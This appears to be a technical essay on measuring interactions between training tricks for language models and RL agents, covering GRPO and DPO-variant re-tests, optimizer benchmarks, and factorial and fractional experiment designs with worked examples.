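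Removing these parts might be harmless if training made only one update per batch. Every ratio would then still be 1, so the two losses would have the same gradient and any difference in scores would be noise. The settings listed for GRPO don't include the number of updates per batch, so it's unclear whether this happened.

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) found in *Clipping Bottleneck* that clipping is the most sensitive part of DAPO. They multiplied each token's ratio by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Training became unstable when this noise could change which tokens were clipped, but when it changed only the size of the updates, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 37% to about 40%. A part such as clipping can be critical in one recipe and unnecessary in another if only the first lets the ratios reach the clipping limit.

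The studies of advantage normalization did not all remove the same thing:

| Study | What it removed | Reward for a right and a wrong answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Division by the batch's standard deviation | Not compared | More stable on easy data, little change on hard |
| Qwen Pilot Team | Subtraction of the mean and the division | +1 and −1 | Peak of about 38% instead of 37%, but at step 280 instead of 140 |
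| Carrino and colleagues | Subtraction of the mean and the division | 1 and 0, plus 0.1 for correct format | Unstable training; 1.5B model ends below its starting score |

The rewards probably explain much of the gap between the last two rows. With rewards of +1 and −1, training still lowers the probability of a wrong answer after the normalization is removed. In a group with four right answers out of eight, the normalized advantages are also +1 and −1, so removing the normalization changes nothing. With rewards that are never negative, a wrong answer without normalization gets zero weight, or a small positive weight if its format is correct. Carrino and colleagues also kept the normalization but set all negative advantages to zero. The 0.5B model's average on English mathematics fell from 25.6 with full GRPO to 17.0, so negative feedback mattered in their setup.

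With exact gradients and no weighting by length, however, adding a constant to every reward would make no difference. The sign matters because each update uses a limited sample, and a batch size of 24 makes those updates noisy.

Averaged over the Qwen Pilot Team's three runs, training without normalization reached an equally high peak but took twice as many steps, so "harmless" is generous here too. In a group with one right answer out of eight, normalization gives that answer a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, compared with 1 and −1 for raw rewards. Raw rewards therefore give rare successes less weight, which may be why learning was slower.

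The KL penalty is the most extreme case. DAPO, JustRL and *Tricks or Traps?* all trained without one, but in *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without it. In that experiment, a two-layer transformer had to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and earned a reward only if every token was right. For sequences of seven tokens, removing the penalty raised the error from 14.5% to 66.6%, averaged over 20 seeds. For eight tokens, it rose from 27.6% to 92.5%.

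This model started from random weights, not from a pretrained policy that already solved some of the problems, and it made four passes over each batch. Its penalty kept it close to the policy that generated the batch, rather than to a frozen reference policy, and so limited how far the repeated updates could move it. Clipping serves a similar purpose but evidently wasn't enough in this case. The result is a reason for caution about reusing sparse data many times, but only weak evidence that language models need the original penalty.

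Another of Kaddour's tests does show an interaction between two tricks, group masking and the KL term. The test masked every group whose answers all earned the same reward, a simpler method related to DAPO's dynamic sampling. This raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7% over 30 seeds. Such groups have zero advantage, but the KL term still acts on them and pulls the model back toward its earlier state. About 90% of groups had equal rewards at the start of training, so the mask removed most of that pull.

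Without the KL penalty, these groups contribute no gradient, so masking them changes nothing as long as the loss still divides by the same number of answers. The fourth combination, filtering without the penalty, therefore needs no experiment. The filter adds 23.4 points of error with the penalty and none without it. DAPO doesn't use a KL penalty, so filtering can't remove it there.

### How unequal tuning imitates an interaction

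A common codebase doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the best settings for one recipe can be poor for another. Suppose a recipe's score is its peak score minus $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of doublings between the learning rate in use and the best one for that recipe. Trick A raises the peak by 2 points but needs four times the learning rate, while trick B raises it by 1 point but needs a quarter of the rate.

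| Recipe | Best learning rate | Score at the baseline's rate | Score at its own best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1× | 60 | 60 |
| With A | 4× | 58 | 62 |
| With B | ¼× | 57 | 61 |
| With both | 1× | 63 | 63 |

At the baseline's learning rate, each trick looks harmful alone, but the two look beneficial together, with an interaction of 63 − 58 − 57 + 60 = +8. After tuning, the interaction is zero. If B also needed four times the rate, the combination would need sixteen times the rate and would score 47 at the old one, making the interaction −8. In general, if the tricks shift the best rate by $s_A$ and $s_B$ doublings, keeping the old rate adds $-2s_As_B$ to the interaction, which looks like synergy when the shifts are in opposite directions and conflict when they are in the same direction.

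The number of settings tried also affects the measured gain. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 equally good settings will score about 1.9 points above their true average. Trying 24 settings for a new trick and one for the baseline will therefore show an average gain of about that size even if the trick does nothing. If only the combination of tricks gets 24 trials, it will show a false synergy of about 1.9 points.

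### Variants of DPO under common conditions

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest re-test by number of methods. It compares 20 losses from the DPO family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and five seeds per loss. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which scored 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

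A variant could beat DPO by several points here without being significantly better. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds, so with five seeds and a strict threshold, a variant with a similar spread would have to gain about 6 points to pass. Many papers report smaller gains than that. ORPO, which adds an SFT term to a preference loss, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant. Its 53.9% is close to the 54.4% that SFT alone reached in Li's main comparison at this size, so the SFT term may account for the gain.

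The study also gave DPO and SimPO the same $\beta$ of 0.1, which doesn't mean they were equally well tuned. SimPO's margin was 0.5, and with length normalization, these values set the unreachable target of 5 nats per token described earlier. When *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, it tried values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10, with margins equivalent to 0.3 to 0.5 nats per token. SimPO then averaged 62.4 and DPO 63.4. The two studies used different models and data, but this one-point deficit is much more plausible than the 11.5-point deficit in the first study.

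Poor settings can't be the full explanation, though. With the same values, SimPO was the best method on the 7B model, at 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made little difference on the 3B model. Nobody ran full fine-tuning at 7B, so that comparison is also missing one of the four combinations of model size and training method.

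Formatting explains some of the reversal. GSM8K's strict marking rejects correct answers in the wrong format, which lowered the 7B SFT model's score by 3.9 points, while SimPO's answers were unusually well formatted. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods whose scores had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5B finished within 0.54 points of each other, and SimPO moved from last to second.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues came closer to equal tuning in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method, on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also added a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ parameter to ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, which originally had neither, and both methods improved. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The remaining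 differences depended mainly on whether a loss compares the two answers directly or scores each one separately, and they appeared mostly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

Tuning effort is hard to make perfectly equal across methods. By the count in *SimPER* (2025), DPO has one setting in its loss, SimPO has two, and KTO, which doesn't need paired answers, has three. Trying six values of each setting with four learning rates would take 24 runs for DPO, 144 for SimPO and 864 for KTO. Giving every method the same number of runs therefore means searching the settings of KTO less thoroughly than those of DPO, while searching them equally densely gives KTO more chances to score well by luck.

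Loss variants keep very little of their published advantage over DPO in these re-tests. There are exceptions, such as Zhao's runs, where SimPO beat even the best-tuned DPO by nearly 5 points. A reasonable default is to expect no gain from a new loss variant until someone has tuned both it and DPO on similar data.

### Transformer modifications and optimizers in pretraining

Pretraining researchers met this problem earlier. In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google re-implemented many published changes to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in one codebase. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* reports that most of these changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that did help had been developed in that codebase or were minor changes. The team conjectured that the gains depend heavily on implementation details.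 If so, the gains would be interactions between a trick and the code around it.

Optimizers have a similar record. Papers have claimed that new ones train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) attributes many of these claims to unequal tuning and misleading evaluation. With careful tuning, the fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. This decline remained after tuning, so it is better evidence of a real interaction with model size than the gap between claimed and measured speedups.

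Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers and found that the ranking changed with batch size and training length. On a 124-million-parameter model with small batches, six alternatives beat AdamW after 1 billion tokens. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second place, behind AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average of the gradient. Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of an averaged gradient, did much better with batches eight times as large. That fits their design, since noise easily flips the sign of a small gradient and larger batches reduce the noise.

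Tuning affected even this benchmark's results. To save compute, the team chose settings in runs near 2 billion tokens and reused them for longer ones. When they tuned again at 16.8 billion tokens, two of the optimizers came closer to matching AdEMAMix. The usual decay rate for AdamW's running average of squared gradients, 0.95, was also worse than 0.999.

A comparison between optimizers can easily include a second change, as results for Muon show. Muon is an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In Semenov and colleagues' small-batch runs, the basic version did worse than AdamW, but a version that applies weight decay to all the weights was the best of all the optimizers after 1 billion tokens. Someone who tested only the basic version would have blamed Muon for the effect of leaving some weights without weight decay.

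## How a factorial experiment measures interactions

A factorial experiment runs every combination of the tricks, or a planned fraction of them, so it shows what two tricks do together. Re-testing tricks in one codebase makes comparisons fairer but rarely shows this. The method comes from agriculture, where a result takes a whole season, so researchers wanted to learn as much as possible from each plot.

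### Origins in field trials

The Rothamsted Experimental Station in England grew barley under all combinations of several fertilizers in 1852, but later experimenters tended to make a few simple comparisons. In 1926 the station's director, Sir John Russell, advised that "only one question should be asked at a time". Ronald Fisher, a statistician Russell had hired, replied in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher couldn't yet have pointed to a successful experiment designed this way.

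Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, worked out the method in detail and, following Fisher, called it factorial. He imagined one researcher who compares crop varieties under a fixed fertilizer and another who compares fertilizers on a fixed variety. Each can dismiss the other's results because neither tested the combination that farmers will use. Two alignment teams can have the same problem when one improves the preference loss on fixed data and the other improves the data for a fixed loss.

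One of Yates's examples is an experiment on peas with 24 plots, six for each combination of nitrogen and potash. A third treatment had no effect, so Yates ignored it here. The average yields in pounds per plot were:

| | No potash | Potash |
|---|---|---|
| **No nitrogen** | 52.88 | 51.25 |
| **Nitrogen** | 60.85 | 54.52 |

Nitrogen raises the yield by 7.97 pounds without potash and by 3.27 pounds with it. Its main effect is the average of the two, 5.62 pounds. Potash lowers the yield by 1.63 pounds without nitrogen and by 6.33 pounds with it, so its main effect is −3.98 pounds. The interaction is the difference between nitrogen's effects with and without potash, 3.27 − 7.97 = −4.70 pounds.

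A leave-one-out ablation of these fertilizers would start from the bottom right corner. Yates noted that if the interaction is real, someone working this way would correctly give up potash but wrongly conclude that nitrogen hardly matters.

### Effects from a table of signs

Three tricks are easier to analyze with a table of signs. This table adds a third trick, C, to the invented benchmark, in which tricks A and B are substitutes. A plus sign in the first three columns means the recipe includes that trick. Each later column is the product of the columns it is named after.

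| Recipe | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 40 |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 44 |
| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 43 |
| A and B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 44 |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 41 |
| A and C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 45 |
| B and C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 48 |
| All three | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 49 |

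The calculation for each effect starts by adding the scores marked plus in its column and subtracting those marked minus. A main effect is this total divided by 4, because the total contains four comparisons with and without the trick. A two-way interaction is the total divided by 2, because the total contains the interaction twice, once without the third trick and once with it. The three-way interaction is the total itself.

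The main effects are +2.5 for A, +3.5 for B and +3.0 for C. The interactions are −3 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and +4 for B and C, and the three-way interaction is 0. An add-one ablation would show a gain of 1 point from C, because B is absent, and a leave-one-out ablation would show 5, because B is present. C's main effect of 3 is the average of the two, but no recipe gains 3 points from C. When a trick has large interactions, its main effect is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a particular recipe.

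Yates also warned that statisticians impose the additive rule provisionally and that it is "not implicit in the data". The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the scores.

### The precision of an interaction

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score when a team trains and evaluates the same recipe repeatedly with different random seeds. Suppose the experiment has $N$ runs, divided equally among the combinations. A main effect is the difference between two averages of $N/2$ runs each, while an interaction combines four averages of $N/4$ runs. The variances add:

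$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}}=\sqrt{2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. For the peas, $\sigma$ was 3.93 pounds, so the standard error is 1.60 for a main effect and 3.21 for the interaction. The nitrogen effect is 3.5 standard errors from zero, the potash effect 2.5, and the interaction 1.5. The interaction is larger in pounds than the potash effect, but Yates could not distinguish it from zero.

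Yates defined an interaction as half the quantity used here. This also halves the standard error, so the strength of the evidence stays the same, but anyone comparing interactions from different papers needs to check which definition each uses.

Every run in a factorial experiment contributes to every main effect. In an add-one ablation, only the baseline runs serve more than one comparison. With $r$ runs of each configuration, the gain from a trick has variance $2\sigma^2/r$, and matching the factorial's $4\sigma^2/N$ requires $r=N/2$. With $k$ tricks there are $k+1$ configurations, so the total is

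$$\frac{k+1}{2}\,N$$

With five tricks, an add-one ablation needs 96 runs to measure the main effects as precisely as a factorial experiment does with 32, a ratio of 3. Giving the ablation's baseline more runs than its other configurations lowers the ratio to about 2.6.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) considered a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect at the usual 5% significance level. The true main effect must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction estimate has twice the standard error, so an interaction half as large as the main effect is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has a 10% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% requires a standard error one quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many runs. At the original sample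 size, interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true interaction.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman (2023), a follow-up under the same title, gives the factors for other cases. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, estimating it takes 4 times as many runs as estimating the main effect. If a treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more runs to estimate.

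Perfect substitutes are an example of the last case, but detecting them still takes more runs than the original test of the trick. Suppose a team has detected trick A's gain by comparing the baseline with A alone, and now wants to show that trick B removes this gain. The interaction is as large as A's original gain, but its estimate combines four averages instead of two, so equal power takes twice as many runs per cell and four times as many in total. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, the number of runs needed rises steeply if B removes only part of the gain. If B removes 70% of it, the team needs about eight times the original total, so a first study with 10 runs would need a follow-up with about 80.

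### Standard errors for the RainbowPO interactions

Zhao and colleagues list evaluation errors of 0.70 to 0.80 points for length-controlled win rates. If every cell has the plain DPO model's error of 0.77, an interaction computed from four cells has a standard error of √4 × 0.77, or about 1.5 points. The interaction of reference mixing with length normalization is +4.88 points, which is 3.2 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be evaluation error alone. The interaction of rejection sampling with length normalization is −2.04 points, only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so evaluation error could explain it.

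The main effect of mixing in the same four cells is +0.74, with a standard error of 0.77. Averaged over the recipes with and without length normalization, mixing seems to do almost nothing, even though the interaction is its clearest effect. On the raw win rate, where the evaluation errors are close to 1.5 points, the interaction is +4.56 with a standard error of about 2.9, so it is no longer clearly different from zero.

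These calculations treat the errors in the four cells as independent, but they are probably correlated because every model answered the same 805 prompts. If a prompt is unusually hard for all four models, most of its effect cancels in the subtraction, so the true evaluation error is probably smaller than 1.5. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the standard error would be 1.1, and −2.04 would be 1.9 standard errors from zero.

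The more serious omission is variation between training seeds. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the mistake of treating a million packets from one network simulation as a million independent experiments. Similarly, asking one trained model 805 questions measures that model well, but it can't show how much the score would change if the team trained it again. Zhao's group published only one run per cell. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the standard error of the interaction rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and the estimate of +4.88 is only two standard errors from zero. In Li's comparison of DPO losses, scores varied by 2.27 points between seeds, although that was a smaller model on a different benchmark. The synergy between mixing and length normalization is therefore clear in these four trained models, but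 it is much less certain that training with the same four recipes again would reproduce it.

### Running a fraction of the combinations

A full factorial experiment doubles in size with every added trick. A fractional design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the information lost is mostly about interactions that are probably small.

The smallest useful example tests three tricks in four runs. The team includes A and B in the usual four ways and decides whether to include C by multiplying their signs, a rule written C = AB. This selects the recipes with one trick or all three, which score 44, 43, 41 and 49 in the invented benchmark. In these four rows, the columns for C and AB contain identical signs, so no calculation can separate the two effects. Statisticians call such effects aliases. A likewise has the same signs as BC, and B the same signs as AC:

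| Trick | Main effect, all eight runs | Estimate from four runs | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.5 | +4.5 | Half of the BC interaction, +4 |
| B | +3.5 | +3.5 | Half of the AC interaction, 0 |
| C | +3.0 | +1.5 | Half of the AB interaction, −3 |

A ranks last in the full experiment but first in the fraction. The fraction is a resolution III design, in which main effects share signs with two-way interactions. Such a design is suitable when a team has good reason to expect almost no interactions, which is a poor assumption for training tricks.

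With four tricks and eight runs, the usual rule is D = ABC, which selects the baseline, all six pairs and the full recipe. Main effects then share signs only with three-way interactions. But the product of all four signs is always plus, so AB has the same sign as CD in every run. The two-way interactions are therefore aliased in pairs, AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. A design with these aliases is called resolution IV.

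In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this design to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: document retrieval, a memory sheet, a checker the agent could call, and a second check before it could finish. They didn't train a model, but the problem has the same structure. They avoided one-at-a-time ablations because two additions might help only in combination.

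The team ran each of the eight combinations three times and scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to reference files. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on average, while the other main effects were no larger than 0.011. The published spreads between runs imply a standard error of about 0.009 for a main effect, so only retrieval's effect is clearly larger than the noise. The largest total for a pair of aliased interactions is −0.02, with a standard error of 0.018. It could come from the interaction between retrieval and the final check, from the one between the callable checker and memory, or from chance.

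Ho and colleagues then ran one of the missing combinations, everything except retrieval. The main effects predict a score of 0.923 for it, and it scored 0.911, a difference within the noise. A few extra runs like this take little compute and can be used to check whether ignoring the interactions was reasonable.

Five tricks allow a much better half-fraction. The rule E = ABCD selects 16 of the 32 combinations, those with one, three or five tricks. Main effects share signs only with four-way interactions, and two-way interactions only with three-way ones. This design, called resolution V, gives separate estimates of all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions. With the overall average, that makes 16 quantities from 16 runs, which leaves no runs for estimating $\sigma$. The team has to repeat some runs or take $\sigma$ from earlier work.

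### The case for changing one thing at a time

Speed wrote in 1990 that Fisher's view had "clearly won the day" in applied science and technology. But researchers who train language models have reasonable grounds to keep changing one thing at a time.

Testing five tricks takes six runs in an add-one ablation and 32 in a full factorial experiment. The threefold saving calculated earlier applies only if the results are so noisy that a team would have to repeat its runs anyway. If the effects are many times larger than $\sigma$, six runs are enough to measure the gains over the baseline. The saving also applies to main effects, but a team that is certain to keep the rest of its recipe unchanged needs to know a trick's gain with that recipe. In a 2×2 experiment, only half the runs measure that gain directly, and its standard error is √2 times that of the main effect.

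Large interactions may also be fairly rare. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey surveyed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments and found that about 41% of the main effects were large enough to stand out, compared with about 11% of the two-way interactions. The interactions that did stand out mostly involved factors with large main effects, and most were synergistic. At that rate, the ten pairs among five tricks would contain about one large interaction. The survey is weak evidence about training recipes, though, because many training tricks repair the same few faults. In RainbowPO, mixing also had a main effect near zero but a large interaction, a pattern that screening by main effects would miss.

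A collapsed run distorts more estimates in a factorial experiment than in an add-one ablation, where it spoils only one comparison unless it is the baseline. Suppose the recipe with A and C in the invented benchmark diverges and scores 5 instead of 45. Each main effect then changes by 10 points, each two-way interaction by 20 and the three-way interaction by 40. A factorial analysis therefore has to treat collapse as a separate outcome instead of averaging it into the scores.

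One-at-a-time testing also lets a team learn as it goes. In *Robust Design*, Frey describes an adaptive version in which the team changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, reverts it otherwise, and stops after trying each factor once. In the invented benchmark, this takes only four runs and reaches the best recipe, at 49 points, from five of the six possible orders. The exception is the order A, B, C, where B adds nothing to A, so the team drops it and ends with A and C at 45 points.

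This procedure can handle interactions because it tests each trick alongside the ones already chosen. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared it with fixed fractional designs in simulations based on 66 measured responses from 27 full factorial experiments. They judged each method by the improvement it found rather than the precision of its estimates, and reported how the results varied with noise and interaction strength. Frey and Wang (2006), in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement*, proved that the adaptive method beats resolution III designs on average when noise is not large and interactions are not small compared with the main effects.

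The condition on noise is hard to meet with language models. If $\sigma$ is 1 point and a trick truly adds 1 point, a team that compares two single runs will reject the trick about 24% of the time. The adaptive method also produces a recipe without estimating the interactions, so it suits a developer with a deadline better than a researcher who wants to explain why the recipe works. Resolution III is also a weak baseline for comparison, since interactions distort this type of design most.

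### A plan for five tricks and 32 runs

Suppose a team wants to test one change to each of the five parts of GRPO introduced earlier: a higher upper clipping limit, no division by the standard deviation, averaging the loss over tokens, no KL penalty, and a filter for uniform groups. There are 32 combinations, and the team has enough compute to run each one once. The fixed part of the recipe should include several updates per batch, because otherwise the clipping limit has almost no effect.

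Before training, the team chooses one main score, a common stopping point, and a way to score runs that collapse. GPU-hours are a better stopping point than training steps, because a filter that refills the batch makes each step use more compute. Naming two or three suspected interactions in advance, such as the one between the KL penalty and the filter, makes them easier to judge later.

The first batch contains the 16 recipes with zero, two or four tricks. This is the other half of the resolution V split, and it includes the baseline. The second batch contains the recipes with one, three or five. Each run gets its own seed, and the team randomizes the order within each batch. If the software or hardware changes between batches and shifts all the scores equally, only the five-way interaction is affected. For $\sigma$ = 1 point, the precision is:

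| | After 16 runs | After 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a main effect | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Main effect with an 80% chance of detection | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard error of an interaction | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Interaction with an 80% chance of detection | 2.8 | 2.0 |

All of these figures double if $\sigma$ is 2 points. After the first batch, the team can stop if one or two main effects dominate and it doesn't need to know the interactions precisely. It can also repeat the first 16 recipes instead of running the other half. This gives the same precision as running the other half and measures $\sigma$ directly, but leaves the two-way interactions aliased with three-way ones.

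With all 32 recipes, the team can estimate $\sigma$ from the 16 interactions of three or more tricks, provided they are small. An interaction named in advance then needs to be about 2.1 standard errors from zero, or 1.5 points, to count as detected. If the team searches all ten pairs, a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, or 2.3 points, keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds per configuration, which would take 320 runs. This plan has only one seed per recipe, but it has 16 runs with each trick and 16 without it, which is enough to estimate the main effects.

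Using one learning rate for all 32 recipes would bring back the false interactions that unequal tuning creates. If the team can run everything as a single batch, it can treat the learning rate as a sixth factor and give recipes with an odd number of tricks a higher rate. The experiment still needs only 32 runs, and all 15 two-way interactions remain separate from one another and from the main effects. Five of these interactions show whether each trick works better at the higher rate. If one of those five is large, the team should tune the learning rate again before interpreting that trick's other interactions.

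The team should choose its final recipe from the estimated effects rather than the highest of the 32 scores, which is likely to be partly luck. Rerunning the chosen recipe and the baseline with a few new seeds would show how much of the gain is real.

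## What factorial experiments on training recipes have found

Few teams have carried out a 32-run plan like this one, but enough factorial experiments exist to show how large interactions tend to be and whether they repeat. The best-known early ones date from 2020 and concern RL for simulated robots, where a single run takes little compute.

### Code-level details in PPO

PPO grew out of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an RL method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In principle, the main difference is that PPO aims to do this by clipping the probability ratio. But the standard PPO implementation also contained nine changes that its paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaled rewards. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from these changes.

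The team first trained agents with all 16 combinations of four details, using five seeds on each of two tasks and tuning the learning rate for every combination. The highest rewards required three of the four: reward scaling, a particular network initialization, and a learning rate that falls during training. The published histograms show main effects but not interactions.

A second experiment crossed the update rule (TRPO's or PPO's) with the details as a whole, with at least 80 agents per combination. The average rewards were:

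| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

These scores give the following effects:

| Task | Main effect of PPO's rule | Main effect of the details | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | +93 | +408 | +298 |
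| Hopper | +73 | +397 | −52 |
| Humanoid | −68 | +288 | −312 |

The implementation details matter more than the update rule on every task, as Engstrom's team concluded. On Humanoid, though, the interaction between the two is larger than either main effect. PPO's update rule scores 88 points higher than TRPO's without the details but 224 points lower with them. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 31 for that interaction, so variation between seeds can't explain it. On Walker2d, the interaction has the opposite sign and is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

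Unequal tuning may explain part of the Humanoid result, because the team searched for the best set of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. The details also differed slightly, since the team lowered PPO's learning rate during training but changed TRPO's limit on policy movement instead.

### Random sampling over many choices

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 training choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five tasks. When they sampled every choice at random, almost no agents learned, probably because most configurations contained at least one setting that ruined training. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups and randomly sampled one group at a time, keeping the other choices at good defaults. They included the learning rate in every group because they expected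 it to interact with many other choices.

A full grid balances all the other choices exactly, so their main effects cancel in every comparison. In a random sample they cancel only on average, and the remainder adds noise, but sampling can handle far more choices. The network architecture group had about 16, so a grid with only two values for each would need 65,536 configurations. The team sampled 4,000 per task. For any two choices with two values each, that still gives about 1,000 configurations per combination, which is plenty for estimating their interaction averaged over everything else. But a particular recipe of 16 settings probably never appears in the sample, and interactions between choices in different groups can't be estimated.

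For each setting of a choice, the team reported the 95th percentile of the scores rather than the average. This is roughly the score someone would reach by fixing that choice and tuning the rest of the group with 20 random trials. A trick with a good substitute in the same group can therefore look unimportant by this measure even if its main effect is large.

One of the clearer interactions was between the loss and the number of passes over each batch. Plain policy gradients did worse than PPO, which the team thinks is partly because they can't handle repeated passes. KL penalties and entropy bonuses (rewards for varied behaviour) helped on only one of the five tasks. The team suspected that PPO's loss had made the KL penalties redundant, and that careful initialization had done the same for the entropy bonuses. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them because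 it kept the loss and the initialization fixed.

### Five ingredients in a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, ran an experiment much like the five-trick plan above, but in pretraining. The baseline is an eight-layer transformer with 51 million parameters, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The five changes were:

- **Experts:** seven of the eight layers get 32 small subnetworks, of which each token uses three, plus one that every token uses.
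- **Muon:** this optimizer replaces AdamW for the hidden weight matrices, with its own learning rate.
- **Hybrid:** six of the attention layers become Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token.
- **Extra normalization:** additional layers rescale the embeddings and the output of each sub-layer.
- **Gate:** a learned factor scales the output of each attention layer, and narrower feed-forward layers free up the parameters for it.

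Sengupta trained the 16 recipes with one, three or five changes, each with two seeds. The score is validation loss in nats per token. The table shows thousandths of a nat, and positive numbers mean lower loss. Sengupta defines an interaction as half the quantity used here, so the interactions below are twice the published figures.

| Effect | First seed | Second seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +96.4 | +100.1 | +98.3 |
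| Muon | +48.6 | +52.6 | +50.6 |
| Hybrid | +36.9 | +36.1 | +36.5 |
| Extra normalization | +19.0 | +19.8 | +19.4 |
| Gate | −2.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Normalization × experts | +24.8 | +19.8 | +22.2 |
| Muon × experts | +18.8 | +18.0 | +18.4 |
| Gate × experts | +14.6 | +12.6 | +13.6 |
| Gate × normalization | +12.6 | +8.2 | +10.4 |
| Muon × normalization | −2.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 |
| Experts × hybrid | −2.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
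| Gate × hybrid | −8.4 | +3.6 | −2.4 |
| Normalization × hybrid | −5.4 | −6.6 | −6.0 |
| Gate × Muon | −21.6 | −24.8 | −23.2 |
| Muon × hybrid | −21.2 | −27.8 | −24.4 |

After a correction for 15 comparisons, a mean main effect has to exceed 4.3, and a mean interaction 8.6, to be distinguishable from noise. Six of the ten interactions exceed their threshold. The three largest interactions from the first seed (normalization with experts, gate with Muon, and Muon with the hybrid) kept their signs in the second seed and were again distinguishable from noise. The three interactions that changed sign between seeds were all small.

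Sengupta concludes that the large gains "mostly combine". This is fair for the experts and Muon but less true of the smaller changes. The hybrid gains 49 without Muon and 24 with it. Extra normalization gains 8 without experts and 31 with them. A developer who tested it on an ordinary transformer might well have rejected it.

The first seed alone would have given a much more cautious result, because it included no repeated runs for measuring the noise. For that seed, Sengupta used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and takes their typical size as the noise level. Because many of the small effects were real, the method overestimated the standard deviation between runs at about 20, nearly six times the 3.6 measured from repeated runs. With that estimate, only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid could be distinguished from noise, and extra normalization and all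 the interactions could not.

Repeating the runs doesn't remove the aliases, so "Muon × hybrid" could partly be an effect of gate, normalization and experts together. To help check this, Sengupta also trained the plain baseline with the first seed. Adding the gate alone to that baseline lowered the loss by 19. If there were no interactions among three or more changes, the first-seed figures in the table would predict that the gate raises the loss by about 1. The gap is roughly four standard errors, so these higher-order interactions probably contribute. There are 16 of them, and many small ones could add up to this gap.

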